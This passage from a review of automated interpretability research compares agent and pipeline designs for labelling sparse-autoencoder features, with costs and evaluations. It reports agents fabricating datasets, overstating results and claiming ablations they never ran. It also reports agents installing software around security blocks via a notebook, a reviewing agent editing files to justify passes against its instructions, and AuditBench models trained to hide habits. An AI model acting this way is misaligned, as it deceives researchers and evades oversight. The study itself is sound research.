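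Another experiment replaced Neuronpedia's passages with a preset scan. A program put each of the 255,994 ordinary tokens in Gemma's vocabulary after the marker that opens a text and recorded which tokens activated the feature. After refinement, this version scored 88.5% on input, compared with 91.4% when DAFI started from Neuronpedia's passages.

The agent could request further scans in a different context, but it did so for only five of the 100 features. For one of those five, the first scan produced no activation. The agent then added "Despite" before each token, and 39 tokens activated the feature, including "soundness" and "flawless". A designer could add more contexts to the preset scan, but would have to think of "Despite" beforehand.

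### Do the descriptions hold up outside DAFI's scores?

Liu and colleagues checked DAFI's judgments against a second model and human raters. The model, GPT-5.6 Sol, agreed with 87% of the pass decisions on output and 80% of those on the functional connection. Two of the researchers rated 40 functional descriptions without seeing the scores and agreed with more than 92% of the pass decisions.

Another test used DAFI's descriptions to choose features for steering on AxBench, a benchmark with its own scoring. A good selection rule should keep the features that steer best. Averaged over selections of different sizes, DAFI's choices scored 23% better than no selection, while an existing selection rule did slightly worse than no selection. The agent had not refined its descriptions to raise this score, so the result is better evidence that they contain useful information. It doesn't show that an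 agent was necessary, because the comparison didn't include descriptions from a pipeline that covers both ends.

Of the 215 features whose input and output descriptions both passed, 71% promoted something different from what activated them. In most of these, the two were recognisably related, as with tourism and destinations. The exact share is uncertain because the two human raters agreed on the type of connection for only 70% of their 40 features. If the true share is close to 71%, a score based only on activating passages leaves out much of what these features do.

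### Why the studies disagree

| Study | Backbone | Agent's budget | Main baseline | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parkhamchuk and Payne | Claude Haiku 4.5 | up to 350,000 tokens in long runs | Delphi, same model | sorting dataset passages, plus embedding | agent 2 points behind |
| Han and colleagues | GPT-5 | repeated tests of four hypotheses | single pass, same model | new sentences; simulation on dataset passages | agent ahead by 0.28 and 0.07 |
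| InterpAgent | GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro or Claude 4 Sonnet | up to four revisions | single pass, same model | average rank on seven measures | no better than chance, or worse |
| Liu and colleagues | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | up to ten rounds | SAGE and TokenChange | new sentences; changes in output tokens | agent ahead by 13 and 39 points |

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of score. Agents did much better than their baselines when the test used newly written sentences, but only slightly better or no better when it used dataset passages. SAGE's results show this most clearly, because the same labels for the same features produced a large gain on one kind of score and a small one on the other.

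One possible reason is that an agent's experiments give a label more accurate limits, such as "can't" instead of all contractions with "n't", but random passages rarely test those limits. Another is that the agent settles on a narrow label that misses weaker or less common triggers, even though text that fits the label activates the feature strongly. A test with near misses and passages from the whole activation range would help separate these explanations. DAFI's input score includes near misses, but its positive sentences are generated from the label, so it can't detect triggers that the label omits.

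The underlying language model probably matters too. InterpAgent's revisions did worse than chance with GPT-4o mini and about as well as chance with the stronger models, and the SPAR agent ran on a small model. But the SPAR study and SAGE used different scores and different models, so we can't tell from comparing them how much the model contributed. Researchers could find out by running the SPAR agent on GPT-5, or by scoring its existing labels with new sentences.

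The agents in all four studies also had more attempts or more evidence than the pipelines they were compared with. The SPAR script comes closest to an equal comparison because it gave a fixed procedure several attempts too. In that comparison, the fixed procedure did better on the score it was selecting for.

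## Which steps can be fixed, and at what cost

Each of the eight steps in the dashboard-light example can follow a fixed procedure, follow a rule or be left to a model to decide, and the evidence favours different options at different steps. In the table, "measured" means researchers compared two options directly, or nearly so. "Inferred" means the entry is based on theory or on mistakes researchers saw agents make.

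| Step | Best-supported option | Main evidence | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Choose a target | fixed list for a whole layer, statistical rule for a known topic | InterpAgent's preset test found two of four neurons that people had found by hand | measured, in one small case |
| 2. Gather evidence | fixed | ten preset examples raised GPT-4's score on FIND's concepts from 0.56 to 0.89 | measured |
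| 3. Propose a hypothesis | free wording, fixed number of attempts | the best of several neuron labels passed an input test more often than a single attempt (90% against 86%) | measured, small gain |
| 4. Design a test | free choice of new inputs for labels, a rule for circuit edges | GPT-4V chose better neurons with MAIA's tools than with preset images; ACDC's 68 edges all belonged to the manual circuit | measured, but not for choosing inputs one at a time |
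| 5. Run the test | fixed | Llama-2 agents made up the outputs of FIND's functions | inferred |
| 6. Judge the result | fixed score on fresh inputs, free reading of surprises | statistical limits on reusing a sample | inferred |
| 7. Continue or stop | rule | the SPAR agent reworded one label 45 times without a new experiment; MAIA stopped after one strong image | inferred |
| 8. Write the explanation | fixed prompt | changes to the prompt moved median detection and fuzzing scores by 0.01 at most (Paulo and colleagues) | measured, on typical scores |

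### Finding something to investigate

InterpAgent, the system from *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, has a separate tool for choosing targets. A user supplies groups of prompts, such as Python code with different kinds of syntax. A program then tests whether each neuron or feature activates more strongly on one group than on the rest. It corrects for the number of tests and discards differences that are statistically significant but small.

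Other researchers had already studied a small Python model by hand and, in about one researcher-day, found four neurons that help it close a quotation. Given 100 prompts for each of 16 kinds of syntax, the program found two of the four in under two minutes. It missed one of the others because that neuron is active on both single and double quotation marks, which were in separate groups. The neurons a rule like this finds depend on how the prompts are grouped.

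It also produces many candidates that need further checks. In a search for SAE features specific to families of languages, the program proposed 753 features for the Germanic languages, and a language model that screened them kept 30.

An agent can start without any groups. Goodfire's *You and Your Research Agent* describes several months of work with Scribe, an agent the interpretability company built to run experiments. In an early test, the researchers gave Scribe the genome of the bacterium *E. coli*, an SAE for the genomics model Evo 2 and example code for using them. They asked it to "find interesting SAE features" related to known biological concepts. One feature it picked, number 2812, is active on DNA that codes for ribosomal RNA. Researchers from Goodfire and the Arc Institute had already described this feature in the Evo 2 preprint.

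Nobody had told Scribe to look for ribosomal RNA, so its broad knowledge may have helped. Goodfire gives the example that an agent recognises the DNA sequences TAA, TAG and TGA as the signals that end a protein, while a specialist in machine learning might not. But a program that tested every feature against every label in an annotated genome would probably have found feature 2812 too. The preprint may also have been in the language model's training data. Goodfire doesn't say how many of Scribe's other suggestions held up.

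Two fixed sources of evidence can fill each other's gaps. Neuronpedia had 45 activating passages for one of the features Liu and colleagues studied, and most showed only the word "the". The preset scan of Gemma's vocabulary found 22 activating tokens missing from those passages, including "inthe" and the Italian "nei" and "nella".

The agent's most specific hypothesis was that this feature activates on Italian words for "in the". The hypothesis got a perfect input score, although the strongest activation in the scan was on the English "InThe". The test sentences were written to fit the hypothesis and did not include this trigger, but a final check against the scan's list of tokens would have revealed it.

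### Writing the tests in one batch

The labelling studies don't settle whether an agent has to choose its tests one at a time, but a study of a different task offers a partial answer. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 language models to have hidden habits, such as flattering every user, and to avoid admitting them. An investigator agent then tried to identify each model's habit. It could chat with the model and, in most configurations, use one extra tool. A run counted as a success if any of the agent's ten final guesses was right.

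Three of the tools came in two versions. Text completion makes the model continue raw text, user sampling makes it write the user's next message, and prefilling forces it to begin its answer with given words. In the plain version, the agent wrote every prompt itself. In the "scaffolded" version, another language model wrote a varied set of prompts, and the tool ran them all and returned the results together. The agent could still supply a hint about what to try.

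| Extra tool | Agent writes each prompt | Tool writes and runs a batch |
|---|---|---|
| Text completion | about 35% | 58.0% |
| User sampling | about 35% | 53.2% |
| Prefilling | about 35% | 51.6% |
| None | 35.5% | – |

The plain tools made no difference, partly because the agent never used plain text completion in two-thirds of the runs that offered it. When it could prefill the model's response, it often chose opening words that the model would probably have used anyway.

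The batch also gave the agent far more samples and a second model's ideas, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of who chooses the tests. Most of the gain came from models that had learned their habit from documents describing it. Still, a fixed stage in which a model writes many varied tests did better than an agent free to write its own. This fits the argument that somebody has to read the evidence before designing the tests, but may need to read it only once.

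Sheshadri and colleagues also gave the agent the results of fixed analyses of the model's activations. The SAE tool ran 50 preset prompts, listed the 50 most active features at each token, and kept only the positions where the features shared a theme. It helped little overall, but on one group of models that were sceptical of AI regulation, the agent succeeded in 8 of 16 runs with the tool and 1 of 16 without it. The listed features concerned AI governance, which led the agent to ask about AI policy.

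For another habit, hard-coding the answers to programming tests, the tool listed relevant features about the input formats of competitive programming problems. But the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the habit. The researchers call this a "tool-to-agent gap". A preset analysis can produce relevant results and still not help, because the agent has to turn them into a hypothesis.

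### Invented data and optimistic reports

Most of Scribe's failures come after a test is designed. Goodfire reports that when an agent can't download a dataset, it may generate artificial data instead and plot the expected trend. Agents have also described an F1 score of 0.5 (1 is perfect) as "meaningful signal" and accepted 100% accuracy at face value when a bug had caused it.

A pipeline would have stopped with an error when the download failed. But it might well have recorded the 100% accuracy without comment, since a program flags a suspicious result only if somebody has written a check for it. In the table, interpreting surprising results is therefore left to free choice, even though agents have often done it badly.

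Freedom to run code also makes an agent harder to supervise. When security settings blocked the usual way of installing software, some agents found they could install it through the notebook in which they ran their experiments.

To catch errors, Goodfire has a second agent review the experiment, either while it is running or afterwards. In one case, GPT-5 found an error in experiment code written by Claude Sonnet 4. Goodfire doesn't count how many errors the reviewers caught or missed.

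Goodfire also thinks it is impossible to say in general when an agent should give up and accept a negative result. For labelling features, though, a simple rule exists. Liu and colleagues' agent DAFI stops when a description passes every test or after ten rounds, and it returns the best complete description from any round. If a repair brings no progress, DAFI has to try another kind or stop. Over 250 features, it averaged 2.9 rounds, using at most two on 145 features and reaching the ten-round limit on eight.

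The description that DAFI returned had a lower output score than its first attempt for only 5% of features, mostly because DAFI keeps the description from its best round. The same rule would have prevented the SPAR agent from replacing a correct label with a worse one, provided the correct label scored higher. The rule needs a score that is comparable across rounds, which open research questions rarely have.

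### Checking an agent's research with a checklist

In his talk *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, Tan (2025) argues that reviewing and trusting agents' results replaced getting agents to run experiments as the bottleneck in 2025. One of his examples is a research agent that claimed to have run ablation studies that did not appear in its code.

Tan's group built a second agent, MechEvalAgent, to do such reviews. Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026), in *The Story is Not the Science*, describe how it works through a checklist of yes/no questions about a project's plan, report, code and data. The questions fall under three headings:

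- **Coherence:** does the code follow the plan, and do the results support the claims?
- **Reproducibility:** does the code run, and does an agent that hasn't seen the report get the same results?
- **Generalizability:** does the finding hold for another model, new data or a related task?

The researchers tested MechEvalAgent on 30 projects. An agent had produced 20 of them, half as replications of published work and half as answers to open-ended questions. The other ten were human-written code repositories. A human expert reviewed each project with the same checklist.

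MechEvalAgent agreed with the experts on more than 80% of the items. It found 67 of the 87 failures that the experts found, and 51 more that they did not. Agreement fell to about 45% on average when the reviewing agent couldn't run the code.

One failure shows why running the code matters. A research agent reported a correlation of 0.66 between a circuit's outputs and the full model's, but MechEvalAgent got 0.72 when it repeated the test on the whole dataset. The report didn't mention that the original code had used only the first 20 examples, and the expert had found nothing wrong with the project.

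In another project, the report said the evidence "strongly supports" its hypothesis, although the circuit retained −4.2% of the model's performance. Experts also caught problems that MechEvalAgent missed. One expert noticed that a figure presented as an average over several tasks came from a single translation task.

The comparison gave MechEvalAgent an advantage. It reviewed each project three times, and an item counted as a failure if any review failed it, while the expert had one attempt. Some of the 51 extra failures may therefore be due to the extra attempts, and some may be false alarms. The experts gave its assessments average ratings above 4.7 out of 5, but they also co-wrote the study.

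Projects failed an average of 27% of items on the checklist's consistency questions. Two reviewers who each failed 27% of items at random would agree about 60% of the time, so some of the measured agreement could be due to chance.

A checklist fixes the questions the agent must answer but not how it finds the answers. In early runs, MechEvalAgent sometimes edited a project's files to justify a pass, although its instructions forbade this, and sometimes changed code it was supposed to copy exactly. Bai and colleagues restricted its access to files and added stricter prompts. They mention that it seemed to find even more problems without the checklist, but they needed the checklist to compare its reviews with human ones. Tan acknowledges that nobody yet knows how to evaluate such an evaluator.

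### What these reports cannot show

Goodfire's account has no comparison group, since nobody gave the same questions to a script or to researchers working without an agent and counted the correct findings. Scribe's rediscovery shows that open exploration can find a real feature, but we don't know its success or failure rate because we don't know how many experiments were run.

Bai and colleagues' comparison is between two ways of reviewing. More than 90% of the projects, which included both agents' and people's work, failed at least one reproducibility item. Agents and people worked on different questions, so comparing the two groups wouldn't settle whether agents do worse. A useful study would give the same questions to an agent, a fixed pipeline and human researchers, and have someone check the results without knowing their source.

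### What one layer costs

Parkhamchuk and Payne paid between $0.39 and $1.70 per feature for their SPAR agent. The SAE they used has 16,384 features in one layer, so labelling the whole layer would cost:

16,384 × $0.39 ≈ $6,400  
16,384 × $1.70 ≈ $27,900

*Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) reports a total cost of about $50 for 540 features, using a pipeline with a commercial model, GPT-4.1, as the explainer. Writing the explanations cost only $5, and scoring them cost the other $45. At that rate, the same layer would cost about $1,500.

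| Method | Language model | Cost per feature | Cost for 16,384 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| One label, no scoring | GPT-4o mini | $0.0002 | $3 |
| InterpAgent, four revisions | GPT-4o mini | $0.0061 | $100 |
| Paulo and colleagues' pipeline, with detection and fuzzing | Llama 70B | $0.013 | $210 |
| Language-specific features, with detection and fuzzing | GPT-4.1 | $0.093 | $1,500 |
| SPAR agent | Claude Haiku 4.5 | $0.39 to $1.70 | $6,400 to $27,900 |

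The SPAR agent costs 4 to 18 times as much as the GPT-4.1 pipeline, but InterpAgent, which also revises its labels, costs less than either of the scored pipelines. The price depends heavily on the language model and the length of the run, so a comparison of designs should use the same model. For each feature, InterpAgent with GPT-4o mini made 13 calls instead of one, used 23 times as many tokens, and took 176 seconds instead of 7. Processing the layer one feature at a time would take 33 days instead of 34 hours, though many features can run in parallel.

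The InterpAgent paper projects a cost of about $0.12 per feature with GPT-5.4, or $2,000 for the layer. This may be too low, because the same projection gives $0.002 per feature for GPT-4o mini, while the measured cost was $0.0061. If the GPT-5.4 estimate is off by the same factor, the layer would cost about $6,700.

More thorough agents use far more tokens. DAFI uses 0.76 million per feature, which would come to about 12 billion for the layer. Even at an assumed price of one dollar per million, that would cost $12,400.

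Collecting the evidence has its own cost, and here the cheaper method depends on the number of features. Neuronpedia's passages come from a single run over 4.72 million tokens, which serves every feature. DAFI's first vocabulary scan takes only 0.51 million and also serves every feature. But when the agent requests a further scan, only the feature under investigation benefits. These extra scans averaged about 83,000 tokens per feature:

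total for *n* features ≈ 512,000 + 83,000 × *n*

One feature therefore takes about 0.59 million tokens, an eighth of the full run. The advantage disappears at about 50 features, and DAFI's method used 8.79 million tokens for the 100 features in the experiment. Five features accounted for all the extra scans. Liu and colleagues suggest that when an agent runs a scan for one feature, the results be shared among all the features under study.

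### Coverage, repeatability and the record

At these prices, a research group can label every feature in a layer with a pipeline, while an agent is more practical for features already picked out for study. Full coverage matters for any search by description, which can't find unlabeled features. But a pipeline can label every feature without describing them all well. Delphi, for example, gives poor labels to features that are best described by their effect on the output.

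A pipeline is also easier to repeat, at least on average. In one set of tests by van der Ben and colleagues, the average detection score stayed between 0.599 and 0.604 across five draws of passages, though the scores of individual features varied more. If someone reruns a pipeline with the same passages and prompts and gets a different label, they can at least rule out a change in the experiments as the cause.

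An agent may run different experiments each time, and Goodfire treats this as an advantage. It gives several agents the same open-ended question so that they try different approaches, and counts agreement between them as a form of replication. Agreement is some evidence against a chance error in one run, but weaker evidence against errors common to all the agents, such as a bug in shared code or a mistaken assumption that the underlying model tends to make.

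The two designs also leave different records. For a pipeline, one program and one set of prompts show why every feature got the tests it did. An agent has separate reasons for each feature, so a reader needs the transcript of each run. Parkhamchuk and Payne's long runs came to between 60,000 and 350,000 tokens, and the shortest of these would be around 45,000 words. The transcripts for a whole layer would be too long for anyone to read, so people would have to check a sample.

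The format of the record affects how easy it is to follow. When Scribe ran its code as separate scripts, it left many nearly identical files with confusing names. Goodfire now has it work in notebooks, which keep the code, results and comments for one experiment in a single file. Parkhamchuk and Payne considered a notebook but chose a small set of specific tools, because these were cheaper and produced more readable transcripts. Whatever the format, the record has to include the code and its raw output, because an agent's summary isn't enough. In Tan's example, the summary described ablation studies that were missing from the code.

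### Combining the two designs

Researchers can fix the outer stages of an investigation and leave the inner ones open. DAFI, for example, has fixed steps and pass marks but leaves the choice of repairs open. Its notes on successful repairs gradually become written guidance for some of these choices. Notes from features of Gemma-2-2B also helped with features of a different model, Qwen3-1.7B, raising the average output score from 41.7% to 49.0% and reducing the number of tokens by 14.5%.

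Another option is to label every feature with a pipeline and send only the hard ones to an agent. Suppose the GPT-4.1 pipeline labels the whole layer and the SPAR agent then investigates 15% of the features, or about 2,460. The agent's share would cost $960 to $4,200, for a total of $2,500 to $5,700, which is much less than using the agent for every feature.

It is hard to know which features to send to an agent. A low score is an unreliable guide because it may be due to the choice of passages. Token concentration, or how far one token dominates a feature's activations, takes little compute to calculate and doesn't depend on a scorer. Parkhamchuk and Payne used it to match features with labelling strategies. But their agent beat Delphi only on the most concentrated features, which were the easy ones, so sending it the hard ones would not have improved the scores.

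Features that mainly affect the output may be better candidates for the agent. A program can list the tokens that each feature promotes, and the agent could check the features whose promoted tokens don't fit the label. But a pipeline that includes output effects for every feature, like the one by Gur-Arieh and colleagues, might make the agent unnecessary. Researchers would need to compare the two approaches on the same features.

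A third arrangement leaves the investigation open-ended but fixes the final test. Only after the agent submits its label, a program draws fresh passages and near misses and scores the label once. DAFI lacks this stage. The test costs little compared with the investigation. At the prices Paulo and colleagues give for detection, testing a label on 740 passages would cost about four cents, or $710 for the layer.

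### Results that depend on older models

Several entries in the table are based on models that newer ones have surpassed. The FIND and MAIA studies used models from 2023, and the SPAR agent and the investigator in *AuditBench* both ran on the small Claude Haiku 4.5. Goodfire expects many of Scribe's failures to disappear as models improve, and Sheshadri and colleagues say that well-designed tools may matter less with more capable agents. The case for fixing steps 5 and 7 could therefore weaken, and checking this would require repeating the tests with a current model.

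The case for a fixed score on fresh inputs doesn't depend on the model in the same way, because reusing passages makes the best score less reliable no matter how capable the agent is.
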